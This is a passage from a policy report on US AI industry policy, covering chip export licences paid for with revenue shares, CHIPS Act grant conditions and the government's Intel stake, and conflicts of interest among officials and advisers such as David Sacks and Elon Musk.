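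Chip tracking could help enforce some export controls. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips and to report any that turn up in the wrong place. This would expose a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but not an army researcher using a licensed chip under a false name. Nvidia has argued that built-in controls would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and make foreign customers distrust American products. That concern is more serious for a remote off switch than for a chip that only reports its location.

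### The legal objections

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it held that the government could charge exporters for a service only if the charge fairly matched their use of it. A charge of $150 million on $1 billion of chips plainly exceeds the cost of reviewing a licence application.

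The government had two possible answers to this objection in August 2025. The first was that the chips came from Taiwan and could have gone straight to China, so they might never have been "exported from any State". That answer is plausible. The second, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, is weaker because they agreed in order to obtain something the government could withhold without giving a reason.

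Taking a share of later sales in return for a licence may also violate the export control statute, which forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Officials could argue that the share is not a fee for considering an application, because a company that gets a licence and sells nothing pays nothing. But the phrase "in connection with" is broad, and if the bureau would have refused the licence without the promise of money, the payment was connected with its decision.

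Collecting the money at the border as an import duty avoids the plain wording of both provisions. The Constitution allows duties on imports, and this one rests on a trade statute that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. But once a chip has passed through an American laboratory, it is exported from a State, so the government can no longer rely on the argument about Taiwan.

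A court would then have to decide whether a duty collected on imports is in effect a tax on exports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, so the duty falls much more heavily on chips that are only passing through the country. It is also hard to see how a chip bound for China threatens national security by being in an American laboratory for a few days. Judges often defer to presidents on such questions, but the scheme looks like an export tax.

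A court may never rule on whether the payments tied to these export licences are legal. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest standing to sue, but they would be challenging the arrangement that lets them sell. A competitor or a member of Congress would struggle to show the direct injury that courts require. Congress could settle the matter by authorising a modest fee to cover the cost of checking licences, or by extending the statutory ban to any payment that depends on an export.

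### Does payment buy approval?

The security objection is that the payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it should judge on their risks. The duty Nvidia pays does not reduce any help an H200 would give the Chinese military. Yet an official who refuses a $1 billion order on security grounds costs the Treasury up to $250 million, revenue the president has publicly presented as an achievement.

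Some evidence suggests that officials have felt pressure to approve licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

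This does not show that the money was the reason. Trump had promised the sales after meeting President Xi Jinping, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for them for months. Either would be enough to make an official hurry. The sums are also tiny for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The stronger worry is that payment makes it hard for outsiders to know why the government approved a sale, even when it had a good reason.

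The administration says the policy serves security, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump's promise that it would support jobs and benefit taxpayers. Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on American chips and software will keep needing them, while a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Nvidia's Huang made the same case, saying that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country". When Nvidia agreed to the 15 percent deal, it said that it follows the rules the US government sets.

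The argument that American sales keep China dependent on American chips is reasonable, but Beijing has weakened it considerably. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were negligible. China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. If Beijing is limiting American sales to avoid dependence, those sales cannot do much to maintain it.

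The government could reduce the suspicion that money influences its licensing decisions by separating the two. The bureau could publish quarterly totals of chips approved and refused, duties collected, and approvals to which another agency had objected. These totals would not reveal any company's orders if enough companies applied. With only Nvidia and AMD in the market, the bureau might have to delay publication by a few months.

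### Remote access and the position in late 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A laboratory in Beijing could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that no exporter could legally have shipped to Beijing.

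The bureau largely closed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

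Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. As under the Diffusion Rule, access depends on who the buyer is and what officials learn about it, but there are no worldwide quotas.

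The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Agencies seldom distance themselves from their rules in this way, which suggests that BIS and the White House disagreed about how strict to be. The announcement does not explain the attribution.

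On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters. A 25 percent duty on that amount would have raised at most $600 million. Kress, who took over when Huang resigned that month, did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. The January rule remains in place, so the company could still apply for more licences.

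### Who has to meet the conditions

Most of these obligations fall on chip designers and on the companies that own data centres. Nvidia and AMD must certify supplies, arrange the testing and pay the duty. Cloud companies must screen their customers, protect their buildings and find out who owns the businesses that rent their machines. A frontier developer that only rents computing power in Texas has none of these obligations, even if it trains a very dangerous model there.

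The Diffusion Rule would have applied directly to frontier developers. It controlled the export of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI, for example, might have needed a licence to store such weights in a data centre outside the allied group. Steptoe notes that this control would have been the first on model weights, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed it.

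Oddly, the January rule restricts what a Chinese cloud company may do with the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, even though the United States has dropped its only export control specifically on the weights of America's own best models. Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect those weights, but they may spend less on security than the public would want, because they would bear only part of the harm if a foreign intelligence service stole a model.

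Some frontier developers come under export rules because they have other businesses. Google, for example, designs chips and runs a large cloud service. xAI may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, a privilege most foreign companies lack. An American developer with a data centre in Malaysia benefits from the November exemption, but whoever exports the chips has the duty to report.

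The AI exports programme is the best place to ask more of developers, because its packages include their models and the government helps to sell the packages. The Commerce Department could require any developer whose model is in a package to publish the results of its pre-deployment evaluations and to have an outside expert check how it protects the model's weights. Foreign governments would probably welcome both requirements, since they are deciding whether to run public services on a model they did not build. A developer that found the conditions too burdensome could still sell abroad without the government's help.

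## Public money and government shareholdings in the AI industry

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Companies that took the money accepted duties their competitors did not have. In August 2025 the Trump administration released one of them, Intel, from most of those duties and took about a tenth of its shares. The administration has since asked other chip companies for equity. Frontier developers have received less direct support, and much of the reported support was only under discussion.

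### How the CHIPS Act conditions work

The department pays most grants in instalments, as a company reaches agreed milestones such as finishing a building or installing equipment. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline. A company loses nothing if it misses an "anticipated" date, but if it misses a "due" date, it loses the payment tied to that milestone. If the company has not finished the whole project by the "clawback" date, the department can demand back money it has already paid.

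Profit sharing applies to grants above $150 million. According to NIST's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023), the company must give the government part of any cash flow that exceeds its own projections by an agreed margin. Suppose a company receives $1 billion and agrees to share a quarter of any cash flow above $6 billion. If cash flow reaches $8 billion, the company owes $500 million. TechHQ's *Here are the prerequisites for chipmakers receiving US Chips Act funding* reports that these payments cannot exceed 75 percent of the grant, or $750 million in this example. Profit sharing also discourages applicants from understating their expected profits to get a larger grant. GAO found that the department had negotiated such terms for 27 of 40 projects by July 2025.

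The limits on share buybacks are weaker. The law forbids companies to spend grant money on dividends or buybacks, but a company can spend the grant on construction and use the cash this frees up for buybacks. Officials therefore asked applicants for their buyback plans over five years and favoured those that promised restraint, as Intel did. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* reports that GlobalFoundries won up to $1.5 billion without making such a promise and later announced $500 million of buybacks.

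A recipient also cannot significantly expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an existing plant may add 5 percent to its capacity over that period, or 10 percent if it makes older types of chip. The recipient cannot build new plants in those countries, except for some that make older chips mainly for the local market. A separate rule bars joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities on sensitive technology. A company that breaks either rule may have to repay its whole grant.

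Some conditions had little to do with chips. Companies receiving more than $150 million had to submit a plan for giving workers access to childcare, which an internal Commerce Department email from April 2023 described as "not a preference" (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2025).

### What the government paid for its Intel shares

Intel won a grant of $7.9 billion in November 2024, and was due another $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with secure chips. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay the remaining $8.87 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, at $20.47 a share. The government paid $5.7 billion within days. It will pay the rest under the terms of Secure Enclave, and will receive shares as it pays.

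Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and said the United States had paid nothing for them. The government added no money to what it had already promised Intel, but Intel was supposed to earn most of that money by building factories. In effect, the government gave up those conditions in exchange for the shares.

A later filing, also titled *Form 8-K* (2025), reports that the department removed the milestones, profit sharing and any workforce requirements that the law did not independently impose. The department kept the limits on expansion in China and on joint research, and the ban on spending grant money on dividends or buybacks. Intel's broader five-year promise on buybacks no longer appears to apply. According to GAO, the department now considers all six of Intel's projects complete because Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and it no longer asks for progress reports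 on the old milestones.

The agreement did add one condition aimed at the grants' original purpose. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The condition makes it costly for Intel to sell its factories but does not require it to build new ones.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Trump was handing over billions and "asking for nothing in return". That is overstated, since the government got the shares and kept the China rules. Her objection that Intel could now abandon planned factories and keep the money is stronger. Warren does not oppose government shareholdings as such. In 2022 she co-sponsored an amendment that would have required the department to take equity, warrants or senior debt in return for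 CHIPS money.

The stake has been a very good investment so far. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) put the return at 375 percent in August 2026. On the full $8.87 billion, that would be a paper gain of about $33 billion. Profit sharing on Intel's original grant could have raised at most $5.9 billion. However, the government has not realized the gain, and it lost roughly $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

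### Regulator, customer and shareholder

On paper, the government has little control over Intel. It has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board does not recommend. It can vote freely only where the law requires, where Intel would breach the agreement or become less able to fulfil it, or where a proposal would seriously harm the company's relationship with the government.

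These terms were meant to keep politics out of Intel's management, but they also prevent the government from using its shares for the public's benefit. If other shareholders proposed that Intel publish an independent safety review of its factories and the board objected, the government would normally have to vote against the proposal.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Semafor reported. Lutnick approved of the sale, although it would dilute the government's stake. Any chief executive might consult the company's largest shareholder, but Lutnick's department also licenses exports of advanced chips and houses CAISI, while the Pentagon buys chips through Secure Enclave. An official deciding whether one of Intel's competitors may sell to China knows that the decision could affect the value of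 the government's shares.

The government's stake in Intel could distort the market even if officials do nothing wrong. OPB reported that analysts worried companies would order more Intel chips to please the president. Shapiro, in *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*, writes that the federal patent office might reject Intel's challenges to other companies' patents if it considers Intel government-controlled. Intel also warned investors about foreign subsidy laws, since 76 percent of its revenue came from abroad.

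The government could put pressure on Intel without owning shares in it. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents first reported by WIRED. In August 2025, days after Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Tan, resign over his ties to China, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

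An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December. The notes and minutes are strong evidence of pressure, but a board under pressure could still reasonably decide to exchange the shares for $5.7 billion in cash.

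凤凰网's *特朗普政府被曝施压英特尔交出股权，美国未付费获得10%股份* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same WIRED article, reports that Trump said in November 2026 he had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. If this is true, the president influenced the leadership of the most important AI chip company through informal pressure alone. A shareholding gives officials an additional financial motive, but most of their power comes from licences, grants and contracts.

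Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by moving the government's Intel shares out of the Commerce Department. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the government's stake in the insurer AIG with independent trustees. Trustees holding the Intel shares could decide when to sell them without consulting the officials who license Intel's exports.

### Later stakes

The department has since made equity a regular part of its chip funding. The table shows the programme's main deals after Intel's. Some are final awards, but others were still proposals when the government announced them.

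| Recipient | Purpose | Federal money | What the government receives | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | Light source for making advanced chips | $150 million | Equity | Final award |
| SandboxAQ | AI for finding new chipmaking materials | $500 million | Equity | Final award |
| I-Pulse | Chips for harsh environments | $250 million | Equity | Final award |
| USA Rare Earth | Mining, metals and magnets | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Equity worth $277 million, plus warrants worth about $302 million | Final award |
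| Nine quantum computing projects | Quantum computing | About $2 billion in total | Equity planned | Preliminary awards |
| GlobalFoundries, Kepler, Multibeam and four equipment makers | Chip manufacturing and equipment | Up to $874 million in total | A minority stake in each | Letters of intent |

Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that the Commerce Department made equity a condition of the last group's funding in July 2026. GlobalFoundries, which could get up to $300 million, had said a year earlier that the government held no stake in it. Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, had objected to the Intel deal, saying Congress never intended the law to be used this way.

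SandboxAQ is the closest of these companies to the AI software industry, but none is a frontier developer. The department's terms for research awards would also let it ask for royalties, patent licences or a share of revenue. In April 2026 it added a type of award that invests in a company without tying the money to a specific research project. GAO found no public explanation of how the new research awards would meet the requirements Congress had set. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), a former Trump official told WIRED that the department used to judge deals by jobs and competitiveness but now mainly asks whether a company will return cash.

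### The Genesis Mission and federal land

Trump created the Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. The following month the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

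A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate and does not by itself commit anyone to pay. Some signatories already had projects with the national laboratories, while others had only answered a request for expressions of interest. The developers stand to gain access to the laboratories' scientists, data and supercomputers, which could be worth more than a modest grant to a company that wants to train models for chemistry or physics.

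The department said anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it would not depend on one company's hardware. This is mainly a duty to the buyer, because it keeps the laboratories from being tied to a single supplier. A laboratory that gives a developer access to unpublished data could also ask the developer to publish how its model performed on the research, including the errors that scientists caught. Other researchers would then learn when to trust similar models.

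Federal land is a clearer example of the government attaching a public duty and then dropping it. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. The companies were to pay for construction, bring new clean power and meet security standards. The order also provided for evaluating the national security implications of models developed on the sites.

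Trump revoked that order in July 2025, before the leasing programme had produced a data centre. His replacement order also directed agencies to offer federal land, but it defined eligible projects mainly by size and power needs and did not require developers to have their models evaluated. That month the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites, but the selection did not give any company a lease.

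A lease of federal land is a good place for safety conditions because it lasts for decades and the company cannot easily move the building. It is less clear that the conditions should cover only what happens on that land. A developer could easily avoid an evaluation requirement limited to models trained on the federal site by training its riskiest model on private land and using the site to serve ordinary customers.

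### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", or guarantee, that would make borrowing cheaper. OpenAI had by then committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annual revenue of roughly $20 billion.

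A federal loan guarantee can be valuable to a borrower even if the government never pays anything. If lenders would charge 9 percent on a $10 billion loan but only 6 percent with the guarantee, the borrower saves $300 million a year. Taxpayers take on the risk of default and get nothing in return unless the government charges a fee or sets conditions.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, but that it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

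In a letter to the White House in late October, OpenAI had also urged the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. The credit covers 35 percent of eligible capital costs, so $10 billion of eligible spending on data centres would have earned a $3.5 billion credit. In the same letter, OpenAI supported loans and guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment. The controversy concerned requests and remarks, and did not reveal any guarantee that OpenAI had received.

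Sacks's argument is convincing when a company's customers can switch to a competitor, but less so when a customer, such as a military unit, has built its work around one model. The government might then rescue that model's supplier with little time to bargain. Congress could set the terms beforehand by requiring any frontier developer that receives a federal loan guarantee to publish its evaluation results and accept an outside auditor until it has repaid the loan. Tax credits can carry duties too. The existing chip credit lets the government recover money from companies that expand in China.

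### Whether conditions slowed the chip factories

The reciprocity argument is especially strong for subsidies, because taxpayers bear part of the risk. Opponents usually reply that every condition takes time to negotiate and companies will build elsewhere or decline the money. The CHIPS awards provide some evidence on both points.

The programme started slowly. Congress passed the law in August 2022, but the department did not announce its first final award until September 2024. Samsung and TSMC both postponed production while they waited, and TSMC cited uncertainty about the funding as one reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In June 2026 twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award. By mid-July GAO counted two of them, Bosch and Powerex, among the recipients.

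It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from conditions such as childcare plans, because officials also had to check each company's finances, technology and customers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up reviews but would increase risk and reduce accountability. SIA, the chipmakers' trade association, objected to some conditions, arguing in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that the proposed China limits went further than the law and gave existing factories too little flexibility.

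Even so, the conditions did not deter most of the industry. By January 2025, 19 companies had accepted awards worth up to $30.7 billion, including Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC. *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, Statecraft's interview with former leaders of the programme, reports that nobody on the team had expected to complete all the deals. (Critics used "everything bagel" to mean a programme with too many goals.) The list of recipients does not show which smaller companies decided not to apply.

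Companies mostly kept to the terms of their awards. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, though only about half by the dates originally anticipated. This evidence is encouraging but early, since 125 milestones remained.

Intel and TSMC provide the most useful comparison. Intel had delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 before the government removed the milestones from its award, and it attributed the delay to business needs and market demand. A year after the removal, the factory was still behind its original schedule. TSMC, whose award still had milestones, was reported in December 2025 to be moving its second Arizona factory up from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. Two companies are too few to be conclusive, but customer demand seems to have affected their schedules more than government conditions did. Environmental reviews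 and shortages of skilled workers delayed other projects.

Changing the terms midway can also be expensive. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the non-profit running a national chip research centre, after deciding that it had been created illegally. GAO found that the change of approach resulted in the loss of at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative expenses. But renegotiation has not always driven companies away. Micron and TSMC both announced larger projects under pressure from the administration to invest more for each public dollar.

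The CHIPS experience suggests that officials should set only a few duties for frontier developers, announce them before companies apply, and tie them closely to the reason for the support. For example, officials could require a developer that receives a subsidised loan for a data centre to publish its models' test results and protect their weights from theft, and withhold part of the loan until an outside expert has checked both. Childcare may also deserve public money, but Congress can fund it directly without delaying an AI safety agreement. If officials want shares, they should take them in addition to these duties, because a rising share price does not show whether a model is safe.

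## Conflicts of interest among officials, advisers and suppliers

An official who writes AI policy may own part of an AI company, and a company that advises an agency may hope to sell to it. In American law, a criminal statute governs officials' personal finances, while separate purchasing rules govern the other interests of companies that win contracts. Both long predate the market in frontier AI, where the people who know enough to advise on the technology usually have a stake in it.

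### What the criminal statute forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main rule for individuals, bars executive-branch officials from working "personally and substantially" on a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child, general partner, employer or prospective employer. Giving advice counts as work. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The president and vice president are exempt.

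Under the ethics regulations, a "particular matter" must focus on specific parties or on an identifiable group, such as an industry, so the term does not cover all policy. A contract with xAI clearly qualifies, and a licensing rule for AI chips very probably does. A plan to improve mathematics teaching does not, even if AI companies later hire the graduates.

An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver in advance, after full disclosure, on finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the official's work. Members of federal advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A billionaire whose fortune depends on AI might qualify for this waiver but not the first. The Office of Government Ethics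 explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that ethics officials often grant waivers for broad policy matters but still require the person to stay out of matters involving specific companies.

Special government employees are temporary advisers who are supposed to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 208 applies to them in full, but other rules are lighter. A private employer may keep paying them for time spent on government work, which would be a crime for most regular employees. This lets an agency borrow an expert for a few months without asking that person to give up a career. That is a sensible aim for AI, since few people who have trained a frontier model would take a permanent government salary.

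### David Sacks's waivers

Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks served as a special government employee while remaining a general partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. In the cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, the White House counsel waived "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. In June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo showing that Sacks was selling his holdings in AI model developers and the largest cloud companies, including xAI and Meta.

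Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) counted more than 400 investments that Sacks and his firm, Craft, still held in technology companies with ties to AI. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a campaign group's profile, lists the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding start-up Replit among Craft's investments. In December 2025 Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, many of which require companies to disclose more about their models. Removing such laws would lower costs for many companies in a portfolio like his.

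Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that worked "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in promising ventures, and that the job had therefore cost him money. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

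Sacks's sales of his stakes in xAI and Meta count in his favour, because federal AI policy could affect both companies. The ethics office's approval is less reassuring. The White House counsel made the decision and had to consult the office only where practicable. The counsel works for Trump, who chose Sacks and had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

The figure of 400 investments is not conclusive either, because almost every software start-up now has some tie to AI and many of the stakes may be small. Their value would be more informative. In a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that outsiders could not check the facts in the cryptocurrency waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure was not public. Under section 208, an agency must release a waiver on request, though it may withhold some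 details. The White House could have answered Warren by publishing the value of each holding in the broad ranges that disclosure forms already use.

Lawmakers also questioned how long Sacks had served. In September 2025 Warren and seven colleagues calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have passed the 130-day limit on 25 July. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) cites Craft's explanation that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The explanation is plausible, since someone who works two and a half days a week can serve a full year without exceeding it. But Sacks's job gave him daily influence, and the White House had not published a count of his days.

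Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to Reuters. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Daily Signal reports that its other members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The council is a federal advisory committee, so its members can qualify for waivers under the easier test.

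Two months later, Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign the draft order on testing frontier models, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Section 208 covers only what people do as government officers or employees, so Sacks needed to be free of conflicts or have a waiver if he was advising as co-chair, but not if he was speaking as a friend of the president. An outsider can hardly tell which role he was acting in, and perhaps Trump could not either.

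### Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, from January to May 2025. He was a special government employee and ran xAI at the same time. He filed his financial disclosure confidentially, and the White House did not publish a waiver for him.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, and that he had followed all applicable laws. Musk promised at a press conference that his team would be transparent. Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, asked xAI for information about Musk's government role. The company answered that it had "no reason to believe" it was not complying with its legal obligations. Blumenthal called this inadequate and, in *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI* (Blumenthal,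 2025), tried to hold Musk to his promise of transparency.

Leaving recusal to the person with the conflict is a weak safeguard, especially when that person's team works across the whole government. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Musk's team was expanding the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, inside federal agencies. If Musk personally pushed an agency to adopt Grok, he may have broken the criminal statute, because the agency's choice would affect xAI's revenue. Reuters did not establish that he had, and the Department of Homeland Security denied that Musk's team had pressed its staff to use any particular product.

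About six weeks after Musk left, the Pentagon announced its prototype agreement with xAI. Section 208 no longer applied to him, and the rules for former officials restrict whom they may lobby but don't limit what awards their companies may win. A competitor's best complaint would have been that xAI had benefited from inside information. GAO has long accepted that a bidder in an ordinary procurement can gain an unfair advantage from what a former official knows, but it generally does not hear such complaints about other transaction agreements such as xAI's.

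Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also owned part of xAI. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that his stake was worth $1 million when he took office, and that he gained $24 million by selling his shares after xAI had won a defence deal. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. That may well be true, since new officials often get months to sell, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

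Even so, Michael managed the department's dealings with the whole industry. Any xAI shares he still held during the talks with Anthropic would have mattered too, because xAI stood to gain if a competitor lost its place. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by keeping new officials away from AI suppliers until they have sold. (The recusal rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for model reviewers concerned disputes between agencies and developers, so it would not have covered personal shareholdings.)

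### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted them to serve as part-time senior advisers for roughly 120 hours a year, and they kept their civilian jobs.

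Sankar and Bosworth described their decision as patriotic. The Army said the four would not work on projects involving their employers or pass information to them. The law supports part of that promise. Reserve officers on short training duty count as special government employees, and section 208 covers an employer's financial interests as well as the officer's own. If Sankar advised the Army on a Palantir contract, he could be committing a crime.

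Conflicts in general advice are much harder to prevent. Suppose Sankar recommends that the Army spend less on vehicles and more on commercial data software. That advice may be too broad to count as a particular matter, yet Palantir would probably gain more from it than almost any other company. He might also be right, and the Army recruited him because he knows the subject.

Seven weeks after the ceremony, the Army announced that it had combined 75 existing contracts into one agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. An agreement of that size presumably took many months to prepare, so the timing is poor evidence that the commission helped. The Army could reduce suspicion by publishing the subjects on which each of the four has advised and naming the office that checks their recusals.

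### Former officials and the case of Rhombus Power

The rules on leaving government restrict what former officials do more than where they work. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on personally and substantially in office. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Retired generals and admirals may not lobby the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank. Some procurement officials must wait a year before taking pay from a company whose large contract they handled. New officials normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year.

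Most of these limits expire long before the official's contacts lose their value. On 29 October 2026, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation of Rhombus Power, which sells AI forecasts of world events to the military. According to POGO, the company's chief executive, Anshu Roy, claimed that its platform had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, "almost to the day". Former generals and officials introduced Roy to people in government and praised his products.

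One of the advisers was Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama and managing partner of the consultancy WestExec Advisors. When a deal with Special Operations Command (SOCOM) was at risk, Roy wrote to her, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM", and suggested that she talk to the commander. Critics call such work "shadow lobbying", because consultants can help clients reach officials without registering as lobbyists. Flournoy left the Pentagon in 2012, so the temporary limits on her contacts there had expired years earlier.

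Citing emails, military assessments, former employees and officials, POGO found that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Military officials warned the company's staff several times to stop bypassing official contracting channels. Staff in at least one command believed that Rhombus was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. A former vice president is suing the company, alleging that it mishandled classified information to make products it sold overseas seem more capable than they were. Rhombus told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found nothing to corroborate the allegations.

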